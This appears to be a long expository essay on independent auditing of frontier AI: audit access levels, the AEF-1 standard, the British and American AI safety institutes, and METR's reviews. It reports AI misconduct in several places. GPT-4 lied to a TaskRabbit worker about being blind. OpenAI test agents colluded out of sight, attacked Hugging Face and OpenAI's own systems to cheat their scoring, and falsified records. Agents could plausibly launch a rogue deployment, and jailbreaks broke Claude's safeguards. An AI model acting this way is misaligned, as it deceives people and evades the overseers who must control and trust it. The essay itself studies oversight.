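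Incident sharing helps only after something has gone wrong. If a company disclosed that a user had obtained a workable recipe, that would cast doubt on the earlier tests, but a lack of disclosures would mean little unless outsiders knew that the company reported everything. Companies have good reason to keep quiet, because the one that reports an incident is embarrassed alone, while its competitors also learn from it. The 2020 report proposed that a neutral body collect incidents in confidence and remove the names.

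The software mechanisms would mostly give auditors better evidence. An audit trail, a traceable log like an airliner's flight recorder, could show which version of a system the testers used and when. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, might eventually show whether a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen contains the knowledge needed to make it. The report warned that a misleading explanation of a model's workings could create unjustified trust.

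Good test questions about bioweapons are themselves dangerous, and the company doesn't want to hand over its model. Encrypted computation could solve this problem by letting one party run its questions on another party's model without either seeing the other's secrets, though it takes extra computing time.

In remote attestation, a computer's hardware uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. An outsider could use this to confirm that the model answering customers is the one the auditor examined. Precise accounting of computing power could show that a company had much more than it reported using on a project, giving an auditor reason to ask what else it was training. Academics could repeat some of the tests if they had more computing power of their own.

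The 2020 report called auditing a possible "meta-mechanism", because an auditor can also judge how well red teaming and other checks were done. This is probably one reason so much later work focused on audits.

### What an auditor needs

The 2020 report mostly dealt with developers who want to be believed and therefore let the auditor in. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, focused more on auditors whom the company has not invited. It compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and reviewed the evidence on how well the parts of those systems work. The systems varied so much that calling something an audit guaranteed very little. Raji and her colleagues concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account. According to Adan and colleagues, this work shows that auditors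 also need access to the model, legal protection and recognised standing. Comparing other industries can show that these conditions matter, but not which conditions would work for a frontier developer.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, dealt with access. They reviewed existing testing methods and compared what an auditor can do with different kinds of it:

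- **Black-box access:** the auditor sends the model inputs and sees its outputs.
- **White-box access:** the auditor can also examine and alter the model's internal workings, including its weights.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor can see how the company built and tested the model, including code, documents, training data and internal results.

If a model refuses a question about a virus, a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. A white-box tester can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, then ask again. The tester can also use the model's internals to search systematically for prompts that defeat its safeguards. The company's documents might show whether it had removed virology papers from the training data.

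Companies worry that deeper access will lead to theft. Casper and his colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises. They also conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because finding no problems means much less when the auditor could only ask questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, noting that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any kind of model. It also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for a frontier model, which might recognise a test and behave differently, though it may be true of a program that scores loan applications.

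Uninvited testers who try to get bioweapon advice from a commercial model may be breaking its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to do either to people doing good-faith safety research. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues support a narrower version that would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. The condition is reasonable, since someone planning an attack could also claim to be doing research, but it would give a lot of power to whoever writes the best practices.

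### The Brundage institute and its levels of assurance

Brundage left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Their donations suggest that some insiders see a need for audits, but accepting their money may conflict with the institute's call for independent auditors.

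*Frontier AI Auditing*, published with the launch, proposes much more than a task force. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks. People moving in either direction between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

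The four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much they can prove. At level 1, the highest that current practice reaches, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and his colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines its risks more broadly. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

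For the bioweapon claim, a level 1 auditor might confirm that the company's records describe a sound test. A level 2 auditor might also interview the people who ran it and look for records the company had not volunteered. Only a level 4 auditor could rule out that the company had staged the test or shown the auditor a different model. The authors think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit assumes some honesty from the company.

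### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that includes METR, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum terms for outside testing. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and the standard dates from 4 December 2025. AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of the US government's centre for testing AI.

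According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators can at least query the model freely, and ideally access its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and how they present the results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. These terms apply once an evaluator has access to a model, but they do not give anyone the right to test one.

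The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the independence rules have many gaps. He is unsympathetic to the AI-safety community and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but his objections don't depend on that view. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that the AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of this from METR's own published disclosures, and AEF-1 does contain a general duty to disclose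 conflicts, so the case counts against the checklist more than against the whole standard.

Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 forbids an assessor from being controlled by the developer it evaluates but does not expressly forbid control by that developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

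These gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be much harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot do so. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, asks for stricter limits on business ties, but companies would still decide whom to invite.

### The 2020 list in 2026

Several of the 2020 mechanisms now exist in some form. The leading developers run red-team exercises, and some have paid safety bounties. Outside audits have begun, though mostly on the companies' terms. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together,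 had started a public incident database by 2020. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities with each other, though the public does not receive it.

The technical mechanisms have progressed less evenly. In 2020 secure enclaves, protected areas that shield data and programs from the rest of a computer, were available only on general-purpose hardware, but Nvidia has since built similar protection into its AI chips. Measuring computing power matters more now that legal thresholds depend on it, but developers do the measuring themselves. Developers and cloud companies offer researchers free computing credits, but Adan and colleagues say these give only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. Researchers are still working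 out how a company could prove its claims to someone who suspects it of lying, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the work.

### Audits without agreed standards

An audit that follows no agreed standard could be worse than no audit. People who hear that outsiders have examined a model may relax without asking what the audit covered, and legislators may decide they don't need to act. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system might protect AI companies more than people. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most regulations and frameworks lack guidance on how to report an audit rigorously.

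Brundage, Avin and colleagues took their model of earned trust from aviation. They wrote that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity. In a footnote, they conceded that recent crashes had shown the weaknesses of even this system. Aviation had detailed standards when Boeing certified most of the 737 MAX itself, so agreeing on standards would not be enough for AI either. Brundage and colleagues also drew on finance, hoping that auditors would stay honest to protect their reputations, since companies prefer credible auditors. That incentive failed at Arthur Andersen, which had a valuable reputation but also earned large fees from Enron.

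They had a better answer, a method that engineers already use for safety-critical systems. The developer states a claim and gives the argument and evidence for it, and the auditor looks for weaknesses at each step. Without a common standard, this works fairly well for a claim that a company tested whether a model could help make bioweapons before releasing it, because that is mostly a question of fact. It works much less well for a claim that the model is safe enough to release, because someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable, and a private auditor has no authority to decide that for everyone else.

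The objection is therefore much stronger against a certificate that a model is safe than against a report of what the auditor checked and what access the auditor had. Without such a report, the public has only the company's own account, which may not follow an agreed standard either.

Work on standards has started. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI testing institute, announced that the international network of such institutes had completed its first guide to best practice. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and help fund them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also worry that audits will become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. A company could then pass every check on a list written for an earlier generation of models.

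## The British and American AI safety institutes: founding, renaming and budgets

In the first week of November 2023, the British and American governments each announced a public body to test the most capable AI models. Unlike private auditors, which might need fees from the companies they test, these bodies did not, and their staff could work with secret information about weapons. Neither government gave its testers the right to demand access to a company's models.

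### Two institutes in one week

Britain's institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Sunak hosted governments and AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and used it to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

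They argued that most tests of leading models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results, and that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. The institute would examine whether a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, how it affected society (including through bias and manipulation), how well its safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of it.

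Ministers also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its refusal to declare systems safe was reasonable, since tests can miss what a model is able to do. But the institute's limited role also meant that a bad finding had no automatic consequence.

In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. It also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their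 own safety tests. Two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute had no right to test companies' models itself.

The two bodies had similar powers but very different resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the American one "tiny" and put its funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

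| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A far smaller team |
| Annual budget in 2026 | Roughly $80 million | $10 million |

### Testing by agreement

At Bletchley, the leading companies accepted in principle that governments should test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to models before release. The institute could do little except keep asking for access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

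In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US institute that gave it access to major new models before and after release and committed both sides to joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The institute would send its findings to the developer and share the work with its British counterpart. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could decline to renew.

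On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published the results of their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before its release that October. The American team gave it machine-learning problems, scored so that 0% meant no improvement on the starting point and 100% meant as much improvement as the best human had managed. The model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model. On hacking tasks that the British team rated at apprentice level, it succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best earlier model.

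The results on safeguards were worse for Anthropic. The Americans tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British team also routinely got past the safeguards.

This was real outside testing, and its most embarrassing result became public, but only four weeks after the release, which Anthropic had decided on alone. In October, the public had only the company's word that the safeguards were sound. The testers also warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

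More companies joined later, and by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to the American body, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by the law firm Taft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons.

### Repeal, the Paris speech and two new names

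President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 23 January, according to the White House list of his AI orders. The repeal ended the companies' duty to report their largest training runs but did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had created under its own authority. The voluntary agreements also survived.

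On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to Bletchley. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". His more serious argument was that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Accelerationists and open-source advocates had raised the same worry about regulatory capture in 2023. Like Jeremy Howard's case against licensing, this argument applies much less to a public laboratory that tests the big companies' products and can't exclude their competitors. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reposted, cites the speech in its introduction.

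The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired staff, which could have severely weakened an institute barely a year old. NIST ultimately dismissed far fewer. In March Wired found that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and called for reducing "ideological bias".

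Britain renamed its institute first, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would work with government departments, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (Security Informed, 2025), and set up a team on criminal misuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the production of child sexual abuse images among that team's subjects. The institute's remit no longer included bias or free speech.

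In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with companies, test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assess foreign models. It soon published critical evaluations of China's DeepSeek. Lutnick also told it to help guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments, which fits poorly with its job of testing the same companies impartially.

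### The budgets, year by year

Supporters of the institutes often say the American one was defunded. The word covers several different things, which the US budget process makes easy to confuse. A president requests money, Congress may authorize a programme up to some amount, and a separate law appropriates what the agency can spend.

| US fiscal year | Requested or proposed | Outcome for the institute |
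|---|---|---|
| 2024 | New body, with no earlier budget to cut | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | Biden requested about $48 million | No comparable increase |
| 2026 | Trump proposed cutting NIST as a whole by about $325 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | Members of Congress proposed authorizing $20 million or $100 million | Still $10 million a year in November 2026 |

The only large cut on this list is a proposal, and it applied to all of NIST. Congress left the institute's $10 million in place but refused Biden's request for almost five times as much. Inflation has since reduced what that money will buy, while the number of companies and models to test has grown. "Denied growth" is therefore more accurate than "defunded", though the effect on a small laboratory may be similar. The loss of experienced people has probably done more damage than any budget decision.

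Wider cuts to American science offer little evidence that the government singled out AI safety. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but said it would maintain research on AI. Some of the cancelled grants may have helped people study AI's harms, but that is far from proof of such targeting.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also a Republican, wanted more than $20 million too but worried about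 the bill's later progress. The centre received no new money from the vote.

Ahead of the October 2026 budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that to $161 million and connects the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The sum is sixteen times CAISI's annual allocation. It is a total and not a yearly budget, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million in the budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, but those sums also cover cyber defence for schools,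 hospitals and councils.

### CAISI in 2026

The Commerce Department hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may value good testing, or it may not expect voluntary testing to cause it much trouble.

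Meanwhile the White House had become more interested in testing. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, but he postponed it because he disliked parts of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he worried that the order could dull America's technological edge. He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

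Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process in several steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
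4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose who those partners are.

A company can decline at every stage. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. The agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five companies. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new framework might still build on CAISI's work because so much of the government's expertise was there.

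Trump had repealed the previous testing order, but he now wanted the government to see powerful models early. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. The gain for outside oversight was smaller, because the order covers cyber abilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. The benchmarks are classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so the public may never learn which models did badly.

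In the same week, two members of Congress from opposite parties proposed a larger role for CAISI. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times the current level. It would let the centre charge fees to large developers, and would remove a rule that limits NIST to 15 specially recruited technical experts. It would also require large developers to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive reported immediate objections from safety advocates and labour groups, who said the draft would override state laws, and from some Republicans, who said regulation could hurt innovation.

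Even this better-funded centre would depend on companies' goodwill for much of its testing. Under the draft, it would have to use public or "voluntarily provided" information. Anything a company shared for that work would stay secret unless the company agreed to publication, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerned. Such promises can be defended because companies tell more to people who can't punish them, and air-safety regulators make similar deals with pilots who report mistakes. But a serious finding could stay unpublished in a government file. The whole section on the centre would expire three years after becoming law.

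By autumn the administration preferred to rely on the companies. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but did not explain how the government would check compliance. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that he supported industry self-regulation and planned to change the technology's official name. Federal agencies adopted the new term, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some experts told Terrill (*What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026) that the term was more aspirational than accurate.

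In November two former officials told the Associated Press that someone had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would give the centre more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. Both could be right, but the centre has published nothing since the summer, so outsiders have no way to notice interference, which makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes. It recently reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and its study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*.

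### Britain's missing bill

Britain has given its institute money but no legal powers. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers. No bill followed, and in 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation, at first partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and later to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

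In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This works reasonably well for an AI tool that reads hospital scans, since a medical regulator already knows what a safe one should do. But like Howard's proposal to regulate uses rather than models, it does not cover dangers that arise before release.

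Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, said the institute was on "a delicate path", valued for keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grew. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four international "guardrails", including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

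This is close to what the AI-safety community has wanted for years, and it comes from a head of government. But Burnham still relied on voluntary cooperation, as Britain had in 2023. He "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The law he promised was a cybersecurity bill for essential services. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects that year to be hugely important for regulation. Britain could pass a law binding companies that want to sell there before the G20 agrees anything, though a company might respond by releasing its best models there late or not at all.

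### Security, safety and who sets the terms

ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* quotes Kyle calling the British change of name "the logical next step". He argued partly that people who trust AI will use it more, which will help the economy grow. There is also a practical case for a narrower mission. A small staff can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack far more easily than it can settle whether a chatbot is politically biased. Universities can study bias without secret information, but few people outside government can safely design a test about nerve agents. A body that stays out of arguments about speech also gives hostile politicians fewer reasons to abolish it.

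Critics saw this as a retreat. GovInsider quotes The Register's summary of the new policy, which began "Enjoy your biased, racist AI". The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the British government turning towards military uses of AI, and warned that the models' cyber vulnerabilities made them a security risk. A government that plans to use a company's models in defence also has a reason to avoid finding too many faults in them.

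Both sides were right about part of the mission. The renamed institute dropped much of the 2023 plan's work on discrimination and other harms to society, but it remained concerned about humans losing control of AI. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its directors wrote that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. An institute concerned only with promoting AI would probably not have sent that letter.

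A more basic criticism is that summits and institutes let the companies decide what safety means. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made this case three weeks after Bletchley, drawing on Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology. Sunak had interviewed Elon Musk on stage while leaving out many groups that AI systems already harm. Like the pause letter's critics, the article argues that talk of future superintelligence distracts from those harms. Dobbe also argues that harm arises when software interacts with people and other machines, so nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe by testing it in isolation.

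The article compares AI testing with the case of the Peanut Corporation of America. The firm was covered by a certification system, but when its products tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive had them retested until a result came back negative, and nine people died. The comparison is harsh, but it shows the danger of letting a company control the samples. Government scientists who chose their own samples would have caught the salmonella. The AI institutes fall between these two arrangements, because they design their own tests but the company decides which model they get and for how long.

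Dobbe's point about context is strongest for harms such as discrimination, which depend on who uses a system and for what. It is weaker for weapons, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous in almost any setting, and a tester can look for that ability in advance. The joint test of Claude also counts against the charge that government testing is only for show, because the institutes publicly reported that the safeguards were easy to break.

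The critics have been largely right, however, about who sets the terms. Companies ignored the British institute's requests for months after Bletchley, and technology leaders reportedly helped to get the 2026 American order narrowed. Funding may also make the British government dependent on the companies. When the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute, it also announced a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government will be testing the two companies' products while accepting a gift from them that could exceed the increase in its testing budget.

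## METR and the question of who pays private evaluators

Private evaluators have no more legal power over AI companies than the British and American institutes, and they must also raise their own money. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff study internal models and records, but the companies kept some control over what the public could read.

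### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, her team tested whether early versions could keep themselves running without human help, for instance by acquiring money and copying themselves onto other computers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a trial in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The team concluded that GPT-4 was bad at the overall task of keeping itself running. But the team had not tested the final version and could not train the model further, which might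 have revealed abilities that the trials missed.

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it became METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*. That September it also described "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer promises stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more dangerous. METR points out that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR therefore helped to invent the kind of policy under which it reviews companies. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem as Enron's auditor, though METR earns no fees from the arrangement.

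In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work came closer to auditing in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the Claude Opus 4 models. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR admitted that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

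METR's later reviews were sometimes harsh. In March 2026 METR (2026) thought Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 presented the evidence mostly clearly. Two months later METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of AI doing AI research, and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier work showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

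In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some confidential information about how they used them. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small one. In separate tests, METR also found gaps in the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents.

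### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone on an assigned task. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software would score their work, so that they could cheat. Many had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

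OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI-safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again after they complained that the data were incomplete. They eventually had about 1,300 full records of what individual agents had done and "thought". This was far more than three people could read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

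*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as the outsiders. The METR team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. It also did not examine related incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers, or the company's plans to prevent a repetition. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thought a thorough inquiry would need, including staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour.

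METR's president, Chris Painter, gave evidence about the incident to the US Senate in September. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

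OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited METR to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than a hundred. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, it had lost nothing important to its conclusions. More worryingly, it acknowledged in a footnote that it had considered whether a tough report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes METR easier to trust. It also shows that an unpaid evaluator can feel the pressure that people usually attribute to fees.

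### The assessment of November 2026

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The subject matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could accelerate progress until people no longer have time to test each new model.

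METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

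METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily tell whether the answer is right. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the result as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This description leaves out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

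Anthropic chose the evaluator. It could have picked a different one or none at all, and no law required the assessment.

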